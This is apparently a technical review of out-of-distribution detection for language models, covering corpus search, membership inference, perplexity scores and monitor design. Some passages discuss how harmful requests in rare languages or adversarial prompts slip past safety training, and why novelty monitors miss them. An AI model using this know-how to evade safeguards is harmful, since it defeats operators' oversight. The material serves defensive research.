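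A monitor that used the pretraining data as its reference would not flag the harmful request in the rare language. One that used the safety-training data would flag it, but would also flag a question about tomorrow's weather in the same language. The stage-aware definition makes the problem clearer, but its relevance condition leaves the hardest judgement to the operator, who must already know that a request is harmful to decide whether safety training is relevant to it. A novelty score does not supply that information. Refusals may also carry over from English to the rare language without any examples in that language, which the operator can discover only by testing the model.

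### Data so broad that most text has a neighbour

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the pretraining distribution as a weighted mixture of sources:

p(x) = Σ α(j) p(x|j), summing over all sources j

Here α(j) is the share of source j. The formula shows why a source's rarity is hard to detect from a text's density. Suppose one text in 10,000 comes from beekeeping forums. The density of a beekeeping post under the mixture is then at least 1/10,000 of its density under the forums' own distribution, so its natural log is at most 9.2 lower. If each token of a 500-token post has a probability of one in ten under the forums' distribution, the post's log density is about −1,151, and the source's rarity changes it by less than 1%.

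Even with a perfect density model, a threshold would mostly separate texts by length and by how predictable their wording is. A real model may also have learned the rare source badly, which would widen the gap, but an operator who sees only the total cannot tell whether length, wording or poor learning caused it.

Breadth also makes it hard to find text that is clearly OOD. To study how language models process OOD inputs, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4. They chose it because they expected it to contain no typing errors, which would make text with typing errors OOD by construction. Typing errors are common on the web, so text containing them is not guaranteed to be OOD for a model trained on web data.

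Whether a text has a near neighbour also depends on the unit of comparison. Most three-word phrases in an ordinary email occur somewhere on the web, but the whole email probably does not. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an intermediate unit to look for benchmark questions in web text, splitting each test item into overlapping 50-character fragments and counting how many occurred verbatim. They classed an item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its fragments occurred and "clean" if fewer than 20% did. Of 24 benchmarks, 12 had non-trivial overlap, reaching 40% for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

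That figure is high for material meant to test models on something new, but it should be interpreted with care. For reading-comprehension tests, the researchers searched only for the passages, not the questions about them, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. They found little overlap in the other 12 benchmarks. Their method also misses paraphrases, so the web text may still contain passages very similar to "clean" items.

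### Searching an open corpus

When the training data are public, an operator can search them directly for text similar to an input. Tools for this use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore adjacent in the list, and a computer can find them in a few steps without reading the whole corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses this method to count how often a phrase occurs, retrieve the documents that contain it, and estimate the probability of the next token from the counts.

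Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace on the same index, covering all the training stages of three OLMo models. The system takes a model's answer and finds the longest passages that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of tokens and shows up to ten source documents for each. On 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, this took about 4.5 seconds per answer. An operator could also run the same search on users' requests before the model responds.

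However, an exact match is weak evidence of familiarity. OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the search found one line of its calculation in the post-training data. That line, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, could occur in thousands of problems. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents they retrieve did not necessarily cause the answer. When they had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top result for each conversation averaged 1.82.

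Failing to find a match is also weak evidence of novelty. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind another method on a standard ranking measure, because each new name broke the passage into short fragments that many unrelated programs share. The search tool in *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) can search corpora of a trillion tokens or more while allowing for substituted, inserted and deleted words, which should help. But an operator who uses it must decide how much difference to allow, because any passage will match something if the limit is loose enough.

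Computing resources are no longer the main difficulty. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in the equivalent of 50 days on one large server, and their index is less than half the size of the text. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many developers draw, would take 1,200 server-days. For a closed model, such an index covers the material the developer could have used, but it doesn't show which pages the developer filtered out, how often it repeated the rest, or what it licensed or generated privately.

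### Summaries and stand-in models

Some developers publish a summary of their training content, and European Union law requires one for general-purpose models. Such a summary makes the training distribution partially observable, in Wang and colleagues' terms. It can help an operator notice that a whole language or type of source is missing, but it does not provide the individual examples needed to set a detector's threshold. For instance, an operator who reads that 2% of the text is Portuguese still cannot tell whether that includes any court judgments, and a summary of pretraining sources does not show which languages the safety training covered.

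Another approach is to measure overlap with open models' training data and assume that closed models are similar. Lin and colleagues did this with pairs of a COCO photograph and an object in it. They chose objects that two older vision models had trouble matching to the picture, often because the object was inconspicuous or looked unusual. For each of 50 open models, they counted a pair as unseen if none of the text accompanying the photograph in the training data, such as captions and conversations, mentioned the object. For 49 of the models, the upper confidence limit on the share of pairs seen in training was at most 5%. Only 27 models met a stricter limit of 2%.

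The researchers infer from this that such pairs would be OOD for at least 89% of comparable open models. They are too confident, because they treat the models as independent when more than a third belong to one family, InternVL. The result also depends on how OOD is defined. All 50 models had COCO in their training data, so a detector that compared whole images would have classified all of these photographs as in-distribution.

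The argument is weaker still for closed models. GPT-4o and Gemini were less accurate on the hardest pairs than on ordinary ones, by 26% in GPT-4o's case, and the drops were similar to those of open models. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the pairs are OOD for the closed models too. But they had selected the pairs because other vision models performed poorly on them, so lower accuracy was to be expected whatever GPT-4o had seen in training. OOD status inferred from errors also cannot serve as an independent warning of errors.

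### Membership-inference tests

A membership-inference test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular document was in its training data. Most use the probabilities the model assigns to the document's tokens, on the theory that a model assigns slightly higher probabilities to text it was trained on. If these tests worked, an operator could reconstruct part of a closed model's training set by testing candidate documents.

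Many of the promising early results came from flawed comparisons. One benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles written before January 1, 2017 as training documents and articles written after January 1, 2023 as new ones. Other researchers, cited in *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), showed that a simple classifier could identify 94.7% of the older articles from their vocabulary alone, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It beat the best test on that benchmark without access to the language model. *CheckMIABench* made a fairer comparison using partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of open research models. It compared text the models had already been trained on with text scheduled for later in training. The order was random, so the two groups came from the same distribution. Across six tests on models of five sizes, no test had an AUROC significantly above 0.5.

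Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the tests a much better chance of succeeding. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a stage of 50 billion tokens, but inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs into the training data. They matched the documents in each pair by source, length and difficulty, and chose between them by coin flip. For comparison, they used the Allen Institute's original run, which had the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

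For documents new to the model that the researchers inserted once into its training data, the average token probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.519. Comparing it with the twin's raised this to 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, the comparison caught 3.8% of the inserted ones. If only one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

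Detection was easier under some conditions. A refined statistic with a separate threshold for each type of source detected 31.4% of inserted documents. The basic statistic detected 79% when the training data contained eight copies of a document, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Testing a collection was easier than testing a single document, and 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on the collection 80% of the time. But no outsider has an exact twin of a commercial model. When the researchers instead compared against the published version of OLMo from before mid-training, the AUROC fell to 0.603 and a collection test needed 87 pairs.

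Even a perfect membership test would show only whether an input was in the training data, not whether it came from the training distribution. The held-back data in a classical reference set come from that distribution but were not used for training. An operator who treated every input absent from the training data as OOD would flag almost everything users write.

Most of the text inserted in the study consisted of scientific papers from arXiv. After training, arXiv papers that neither model had seen also became more probable, by an average of 0.042 in log probability per token. Papers that were in the data gained only 0.023 more. The rise in unseen papers misleads membership tests, which check whether text was in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, their test wrongly classified the papers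 as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. For a novelty monitor, a rise across a whole field is useful evidence that the model has learned from that kind of text, but measuring it requires a second model that differs only in having been trained on less of it.

### Perplexity as a novelty score

Without a reference set, an operator may be tempted to use the language model as its own detector and flag text that it finds improbable. The usual score is perplexity. For a text of n tokens:

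perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)), summing over the n tokens

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. The example with two bell curves showed that even a perfect density model can miss outliers, but perplexity also has more ordinary faults.

Suppose a customer's question has 20 tokens. Nineteen have a probability of one half, and the last is the name of a product launched after training, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity is 3.1, compared with 2 if the last token also had a probability of one half. If the same name occurs once in a 200-token letter whose other tokens each have a probability of one half, the perplexity is only 2.09. A routine 20-token question might include a ten-digit invoice number, with one token per digit. No model can predict the digits, so each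 has a probability of one in ten. If the other ten tokens have a probability of one half, the perplexity is 4.5. The operator's score would rank this routine question as more novel than either message about the unknown product.

Format has a similar effect. In one part of their study, Banaei and colleagues compared papers in LaTeX typesetting code with papers extracted from PDFs. The twin had not trained on the inserted papers, but its token probabilities separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.84. When both groups were in the same format, the AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.48. An operator could therefore see a large change in perplexity when customers began to paste text from PDFs, even if the subject stayed the same.

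One statistic in the study corrects for some of this by subtracting the expected log probability under the model's own predictions at each position, so the invoice digits no longer count as surprising. It was the best of the tests that used no comparison model, but its AUROC for membership was only 0.566.

Post-training makes the score even harder to interpret. It rewards the model for good replies rather than for predicting what users write, so the probability of a prompt no longer estimates how common such prompts were in any dataset. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through OLMo's full post-training. The average trace left by an inserted document was 89% as large afterwards, but the correlation between the traces of individual pairs before and after was only 0.32. For StackExchange posts, the AUROC for membership fell from 0.96 to 0.75. A threshold tuned on the pretrained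 model may therefore not suit the version that customers use. Some commercial services also don't provide token probabilities.

### Whether anything is still out of distribution

Even broad pretraining leaves some inputs out of distribution, most clearly those involving facts later than the training data. But it covers nearly all short phrases and common formats, and an unusual prompt is not always unfamiliar to the model.

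If a developer collects training data while two candidates are contesting an election, the data are the same whichever candidate wins, so no model trained on those data alone can reliably name the winner. Zhao generalizes this argument: if two possible worlds match on everything in training and differ only on inputs outside it, no learner can guarantee good performance in both. Yet the question "Who is the president?" may be among the most familiar sentences in the corpus. The correct answer has changed but the wording has not, so comparing inputs cannot detect this drift.

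Private documents raise a similar problem. A contract between two companies may use standard legal phrases throughout, but its delivery date is in no public corpus. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that adjusting the model on unlabelled inputs cannot supply such facts, and that a system has to retrieve them from outside. Once the contract is in the prompt, the model can read the date, but its answer depends on whether the system retrieved the right version, and one cannot check that against the training data.

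New tools change what the model has to do. Zhao lists new programming interfaces and laws among the shifts that language models face, and notes that the target distribution includes goals and ways of interacting as well as text. For example, a payments tool might accept ordinary-looking commands but reverse the meaning of one setting compared with the tools in the training data, so the correct action would be new even if every word of the tool's manual were familiar.

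Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also produce part of their own input. After 50 steps, an agent's context contains its earlier commands, the resulting error messages and the files it has changed. If each step independently had only a 2% chance of leading to a situation unlike the training tasks, 64% of 50-step runs would reach such a situation at least once. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to the results of its own attempts, but earlier versions of the model made those attempts, in the developer's environments. Zhao compares robustness in this setting to monitoring a dynamical system, because the model's outputs influence users, who then change their prompts. A reference set of agent runs therefore goes out of date when the operator changes the model, its instructions or its tools, even if the users' tasks stay the same.

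### If developers published all their training data

OLMo shows what full disclosure of training data makes possible. An operator can draw a separate reference sample from each published dataset, check whether a language appears in the safety training, and search for passages that resemble a user's request. This is especially useful for finding gaps in post-training, where the datasets are small enough to examine in detail.

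The published files still do not contain everything the model learned from. A dataset of reinforcement-learning tasks and correct answers does not include the model's own attempts, which depend on its weights at that point in training. Those attempts are available only if the developer saved them or someone repeats the training. The files also omit a deployer's standing instructions and tools.

A document's presence in the data also doesn't show how much of it the model retained. Banaei and colleagues tracked their inserted documents across 24 saved versions of the model. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. A search of the corpus would find those documents in full, but the operator would have to test the model to learn what it could still do with them.

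## Whether unfamiliar inputs still predict failure

Even a perfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is would be a poor predictor of failure if the model did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In small classifiers, novelty was only weakly related to error. For general-purpose models, the evidence is mixed and depends heavily on what is new about the input: the spelling, the fact, the combination of steps, the length of the problem, or the setting in which the model acts.

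### Models trained from scratch on known data

The clearest evidence for a link between unfamiliar inputs and failure comes from models whose training data the researchers made themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on puzzles about short strings of letters. The puzzles used two operations, a shift that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and a rotation that moves the first letter to the end. In the main experiment, each puzzle required two operations in a row, and the models learned to write out the intermediate string, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. For example, a shift followed by a rotation turns LIME into YVZR and then VZRY.

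The models got the whole chain right every time on pairs of operations they had trained on. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which was rotation twice, got only 0.01% of the chains right, although they had practised rotation as part of other pairs. When the test included an operation that was absent from the training data, the models got no chains right. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four.

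Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such failures. Let R(test) be the model's expected loss on new inputs, R(train) its average loss on n training examples, and B the largest possible loss. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(test) ≤ R(train) + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

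This is only an upper limit, so it guarantees good performance when Δ is small but does not predict bad performance when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, which the loss can never exceed, so the formula gives the operator no information about performance on inputs that are very different from the training data.

In one of the experiments, the researchers trained models to apply a letter shift and a rotation in one order, then tested them on the reverse order. The models' written steps were always wrong, but their final answers were always right because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. A novelty monitor would have been right to flag every puzzle if the operator cared about the reasoning, but none if only the answer mattered.

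The models in these experiments were trained on at most three combinations of operations, which put little pressure on them to learn a general rule for combining operations. Training on millions of different tasks creates much more pressure to learn such a rule. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of puzzle, but fine-tuning on one narrow task may itself have made the models less flexible. The failures were also easy to repair with further fine-tuning. A model quickly learned to handle the missing kind of example when as little as 0.015% of the fine-tuning data was of that kind.

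### Typing errors and bad transcripts

Suresh and colleagues also used a controlled setting, a small model trained on stories without typing errors. They analyzed it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they put a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. They interpret the extra features as spurious concepts. This result shows that unfamiliar text changes the model's internal activations, but not that it makes the model's answers worse.

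In one test, adding typos to 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%, that of GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and that of the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. The reasoning model lost the fewest points, but its error rate rose by 55%, the largest proportional increase of the three. Most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

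Corrupted text therefore predicts errors, but novelty may not be the reason. All three models had presumably been trained on plenty of misspelled text from the web. A typo can also destroy information, as when it turns "not" into "now", and that would mislead even a reader used to typos. The damage also did not grow in proportion to the corruption. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when the share of misspelled words rose from zero to 5%, and only another 6.1 points when it rose from 5% to 75%.

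Transcripts from speech-recognition software are a more natural example. Llama answered 49.5% of questions correctly when it read a machine transcript of a passage and 60.0% when it read the original. The model was then fine-tuned so that its features on transcripts looked more like its features on clean text. Accuracy rose to 58.3% on transcripts and 67.9% on clean text, so the gap narrowed by only about a point. Most of the benefit seems to have come from something other than making the transcripts more familiar.

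Operators also have to choose a novelty score, and the scores can disagree. On stories with typos in 20% of the words, the score that Suresh and colleagues derived from the autoencoder had a correlation of less than 0.09 in absolute value with two established scores, entropy and the Mahalanobis distance. An operator who switched from the autoencoder score to either of the others would flag largely different inputs. A spelling check for typos, or the speech-recognition software's confidence score for bad transcripts, may be a better signal than any of these three, and neither requires knowledge of the training data.

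### Improbable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that rarity matters for large models. It argues that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because the same rule applies to every letter. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable.

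This effect would be hard for an input monitor to use. The effect depended on how probable the decoded sentence was, and a message in cipher looks like gibberish whether that sentence is ordinary or strange. The operator doesn't have the sentence until the model or someone else decodes the message.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. o1's accuracy on the cipher was much higher, but still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

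They also compared common tasks with rare variants of them. Earlier models were good at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and much worse at using the second letters, but o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one. The gap returned when the researchers made other tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", for example, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Even on the acronyms, where rarity barely affected its accuracy, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one.

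Later, similar tests give mixed results. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models with questions about structurally complex sentences, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* reports that Claude without extended reasoning correctly answered 18.0% of the hardest questions about the most complex sentences when the events were plausible and 15.6% when they were implausible. With extended reasoning, its accuracy rose to 58.8% and 60.8% respectively, so the small disadvantage of implausible sentences disappeared. Claude also gained more on implausible sentences when the questions were easier, but Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible ones.

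*Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a harder cipher, in which each letter stood for an arbitrary other letter and the model did not know the original language. When the hidden text was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently fell back on guessing English, the most common possibility. But the task is both difficult and rare, and this test cannot separate the effects of difficulty and rarity.

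### Rare and recent facts

Rarity matters most clearly for facts, because a model cannot work out the year a village church was built the way it can work out an unfamiliar sum. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of earlier work, concludes that larger models are better on average but still fail on rare, specialist, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models with 163 million parameters could not reliably learn rare facts from ordinary text, and the researchers had to add synthetic examples. How often a fact must occur before a model learns it therefore depends partly on the model's size.

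Models tend to recall facts better when those facts appear more often in training, but there are many exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model's recall of facts during pretraining and counted how often each fact's subject and answer occurred together in each interval of 20,000 training steps. The model recalled frequent facts better overall, but it forgot 5.2% of the facts that occurred more than 1,000 times in an interval and learned 8% of those that occurred between one and ten times.

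To use this link for a question like "When was the church in this village built?", an operator would ideally count how often the village, the church and the date occur together in the training data. A score for the whole sentence is much less useful, because the question is ordinary apart from the village's name, which barely affects the score. The operator can't include the date in the count, since that is what the user is asking for, but with an open corpus they can count how often the village and the church are mentioned together. With a closed model, the count has to come from a public substitute such as an archive of web pages.

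Operators don't need such a count for events after the training data ends. A simple rule can send questions about those events to a search engine. This uses the link between novelty and error without measuring statistical novelty.

### New combinations and longer problems

The letter-string puzzles suggested that models fail when they must combine familiar steps in a new way. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) provides similar evidence for large models. On randomly generated language tasks that no model could have been trained on, popular large models did worse than simple language-model baselines.

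Results in mathematics from late 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general rule that unfamiliar inputs predict failure. Since 1999 computer scientists had worked with the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, written in a certain form, can be true. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. Many papers showed that other problems must also be hard if the hypothesis holds.

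In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, together with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. The new algorithm takes roughly 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, so for every positive c the exponent is below cn once n is large enough. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. No published solution existed for a model to copy, and much of the relevant text in any training corpus would have treated the hypothesis as a working assumption.

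The problem was partly familiar, since thousands of pages discuss 3-SAT and the proof may combine techniques that are individually well known. But the small models failed almost every time on this kind of new combination of known parts. Whether the large models reached such results by reasoning is disputed, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled. An operator only needs to know whether the answer is right, and in this case a proof checker can establish that without reference to the training data.

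Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems, but the AI had solved under 10% of those it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Difficulty explains the failures at least as well as novelty does, since human experts had also failed to solve these problems. None of the problems had a published solution, so a monitor that flagged the lack of one would have flagged them all, including those the AI solved, and could not have told the operator which answers to trust.

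The evidence on length is similar. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained models to plan routes across small grid maps and tested them under several shifts, including changes in map size. The models were trained on the same maps, but their performance under these shifts depended on the format of the reasoning they had learned to write. Larger maps were therefore harder for some models than for others, even though they were equally new to all of them. Length is at least easy to measure, so an operator can plot a particular model's error rate against it and find where errors begin to rise.

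### New goals and settings

There is much less evidence on changes of goal or setting. Zhao and colleagues varied the task, length and format of their puzzles, but acknowledge that they did not study shifts in language or cultural context. This gap matters most for agents, because an action that is right in one setting may be harmful in another.

Suppose an agent has learned to free up disk space by deleting old log files. It does this correctly on a test server, then runs the same command on a hospital's server, where the law requires those logs to be kept. The command is ordinary, and the server's file names may look much like those in the training data. The action is wrong only because of the legal requirement, which may not appear in the agent's input. A monitor that measures the novelty of text is unlikely to catch this mistake.

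In real deployments, several things also tend to change at once. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clinician who asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients, and argue that methods designed for one kind of shift do disproportionately badly when shifts coincide. They also point out that different kinds of novelty need different responses. A question about yesterday's news needs a search, multiplying twenty-digit numbers needs a calculator, and an unfamiliar type of medical image may need an adapted model. An operator could not tell from a single novelty score which of these to use.

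### Errors on familiar material

Familiarity can itself cause mistakes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on standard and counterintuitive probability exercises. Models did markedly worse on the counterintuitive ones, even though many required only elementary methods. The researchers think the wording triggers a familiar strategy that does not apply. Models that reasoned step by step were generally more robust.

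The Monty Hall problem illustrates how this can happen. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. If the host knows where the prize is and always reveals a goat, switching wins two times out of three. Suppose a user instead writes that the host opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat. Switching then wins only half the time. This version differs from the original by only a few words, so it would get a low novelty score, but that similarity makes a model more likely to give the original answer, which is now wrong.

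The same study found that incorrect suggestions in the prompt lowered the accuracy of even strong models. It also suggests that wrong arguments written by other models may be especially persuasive because they have the form and plausibility of correct ones. A monitor that flags unusual text would not flag a fluent but mistaken argument.

### Why safety training is a special case

For most tasks, operators worry that the model will be unable to do what the user asks, but with harmful requests they worry that it will succeed. It may succeed when its abilities extend to requests that its safety training does not cover, as in the earlier example of a request in a rare language to forge a prescription. Researchers call this mismatched generalization.

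The mismatch reverses the usual relation between novelty and risk. A model cannot help with a harmful request that is too strange for it to understand. The dangerous requests are those that pretraining covers well but safety training covers badly, so they look familiar to a monitor that compares inputs with pretraining data. A monitor that measures uncertainty in the answer may also miss them, because the model can be fully competent at the task.

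Pretraining for the version of OLMo described earlier used about 2,900 tokens for every token of post-training data, and safety examples are only part of post-training. But the amount of data is a poor measure of how broadly a model generalizes from it. In the letter puzzles, a tiny share of new examples was enough to teach a missing operation, and a few examples of refusal may likewise affect how a model responds to many other requests.

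Suresh and colleagues offer some evidence that unfamiliarity inside the model contributes to failure. They ran nearly 10,000 adversarial prompts, written to get around safety training, through Llama 3.1 8B and compared those that worked with those the model refused. Of the 100 internal features most correlated with success, the successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and the unsuccessful ones 5.3. Some difference was inevitable because they had chosen the features for that correlation. More convincingly, successful prompts also activated more features overall. When they fine-tuned the model to bring its features closer to those of the refused prompts, it refused most of the held-out prompts that had previously worked, while its accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

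These results suggest a way to make a model safer, but they do not yet provide an alarm. The comparison covered two groups of adversarial prompts and no ordinary requests, so an operator could not use it to estimate how many harmless users such an alarm would interrupt.

### How strong the link must be to justify an alarm

Whether a signal is useful depends on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones, how often the model is wrong, and the consequences of a false alarm. The table shows how the first two interact. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the operator sets the threshold so that 10% of right answers trigger an alarm. The AUROC here measures how well the signal detects errors, not OOD inputs.

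| AUROC for errors | Errors caught | Flagged answers that are wrong, if the model errs 5% of the time | Flagged answers that are wrong, if it errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 27% | 7% |

Suppose a human review of an answer costs $4 and an uncaught error costs $40. If reviewers catch every error they see, reviewing flagged answers saves money when more than 10% of them are wrong. For a model that errs 5% of the time, an AUROC of 0.7 is high enough, but 0.6 falls just short. For a model that errs 1% of the time, even 0.9 is too low at this flagging threshold. With a stricter threshold that flags only 1% of right answers, nearly a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong, but the monitor would catch only 30% of the errors. Where an uncaught error could kill someone, a much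 weaker signal would justify a review.

A novelty score should also be compared with signals already available. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) measured a model's uncertainty on 12,032 exam questions using the entropy of its answer probabilities, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer. The average entropy was 0.84 for correct answers and 1.57 for incorrect ones. If both groups followed bell curves, the published averages and spreads would imply an AUROC of about 0.78. After the researchers asked the model again about selected questions, the averages were 0.94 and 1.26, which would imply an AUROC of about 0.60 under the same assumption. A signal's link with error can weaken when the operator changes the system around the model, so it needs to be measured again after each change.

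A weak novelty score may still add something to a stronger signal. Take the model that errs 5% of the time, with a novelty score that has an AUROC of 0.6 and an uncertainty score that has an AUROC of 0.8. Of the answers that the uncertainty score flags, 20% are wrong. Of the answers that both scores flag, about 30% are wrong, provided that the scores are independent of each other among right answers and among wrong ones. The gain will be smaller if both scores react to the same harmless oddities, such as long invoice numbers.

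Operators can test whether unfamiliar inputs predict failure on a sample of their own traffic with known correct answers. They compare how many errors they catch with and without the novelty score while reviewing the same number of answers. They should test typing errors, rare facts, long problems and any other kind of novelty they expect separately, since a score that works for one may be useless for another. The sample must include answers that no monitor flagged, or operators won't know how many errors occur on inputs that looked familiar.

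## Setting up a monitor against a reference the operator chooses

An operator who cannot obtain a model's training distribution can still define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) precisely against another reference. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues did this when they built MOOD, a benchmark for monitors of misaligned behaviour. Failures that are truly OOD are hard to find for off-the-shelf models because developers train them on vast safety datasets. The researchers therefore fixed a restricted training set for their own monitors and collected seven test sets of failures outside it. An operator can similarly use a sample of normal use as the reference and check whether a prompt differs from it, but the value of that check depends on how the operator chose the sample.

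### Four possible references

A bank might use a language model to answer customers' questions about mortgages. The model's developers probably have a validation set, a collection of questions with known answers that they used to measure its error rate. If the monitor compares new questions with this set, an alarm means that the measured error rate may not apply. This is close to the original purpose of OOD monitoring. But staff tend to write test questions in full sentences, while customers type fragments like "fixed rate ends june what now", so differences in style may cause many of the alarms.

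The bank can also write down the intended use, its ODD: residential mortgages, existing customers, two languages, no tax advice. Rules or simple classifiers can check these conditions one by one. They catch tax questions even when many customers ask them, whereas a comparison with past traffic would treat common questions as normal. But the written conditions contain no examples, so someone has to collect examples for a statistical detector. The checks also miss difficult mortgage questions that the model gets wrong, because those questions meet every condition.

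Real traffic from the first weeks is a good reference for drift tests because it shows how customers write and how often they ask about each subject. It also includes any attacks or other problems from those weeks. If one prompt in 1,000 was an attack, a reference set of 40,000 prompts includes about 40 attacks, and a monitor that accepts prompts similar to past ones will accept repeats of those attacks. A sample collected in February will also lack the questions customers ask at the end of the tax year.

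To build a curated set, someone reviews each prompt and keeps only the acceptable ones. An alarm then means a prompt is unlike anything the bank has approved, but not necessarily that the model can't answer it. The set also covers only the uses the curators thought of or found in the logs. A bank could reasonably combine all four, using rules for the written conditions, a curated sample of real traffic for the detector, a later sample for drift, and the validation set for measuring errors.

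### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

If the bank has fine-tuned an open model on its own correspondence, it already has the parts for a detector. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text x by dividing its probability under the original base model by its probability under the fine-tuned one:

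S(x) = p(x | base model) / p(x | fine-tuned model)

A high ratio marks the text as suspect. The best score in the earlier example with two bell curves was also a ratio, but calculating it required the density of the outliers, which the operator didn't have. Here the operator uses the base model as a substitute for that density, since the model has learned from nearly every kind of text.

The ratio removes much of what made perplexity misleading. In a message with ten ordinary tokens and a ten-digit account number, each digit has a probability of one in ten under both models, so the digits cancel out. If each ordinary token has a probability of 0.5 under the base model and 0.6 under the fine-tuned one, the log of the ratio is 10 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −1.8. For a request for a poem, the fine-tuned model might give each ordinary token a probability of only 0.4, and the log ratio would be about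 +2.2.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues used long posts from internet newsgroups as the reference and sentences from film reviews as outliers. With a version of Llama 2, the probability of the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.008. It almost always rated the reviews as more typical than the posts, because the review sentences were short and short texts have higher total probabilities. The ratio gave an AUROC of 1.000, but newsgroup posts and film reviews are easy to tell apart. On CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant in which the outliers fit none of the assistant's 150 purposes, the ratio gave an AUROC of 0.917. An older method that also used the purpose labels reached 0.982.

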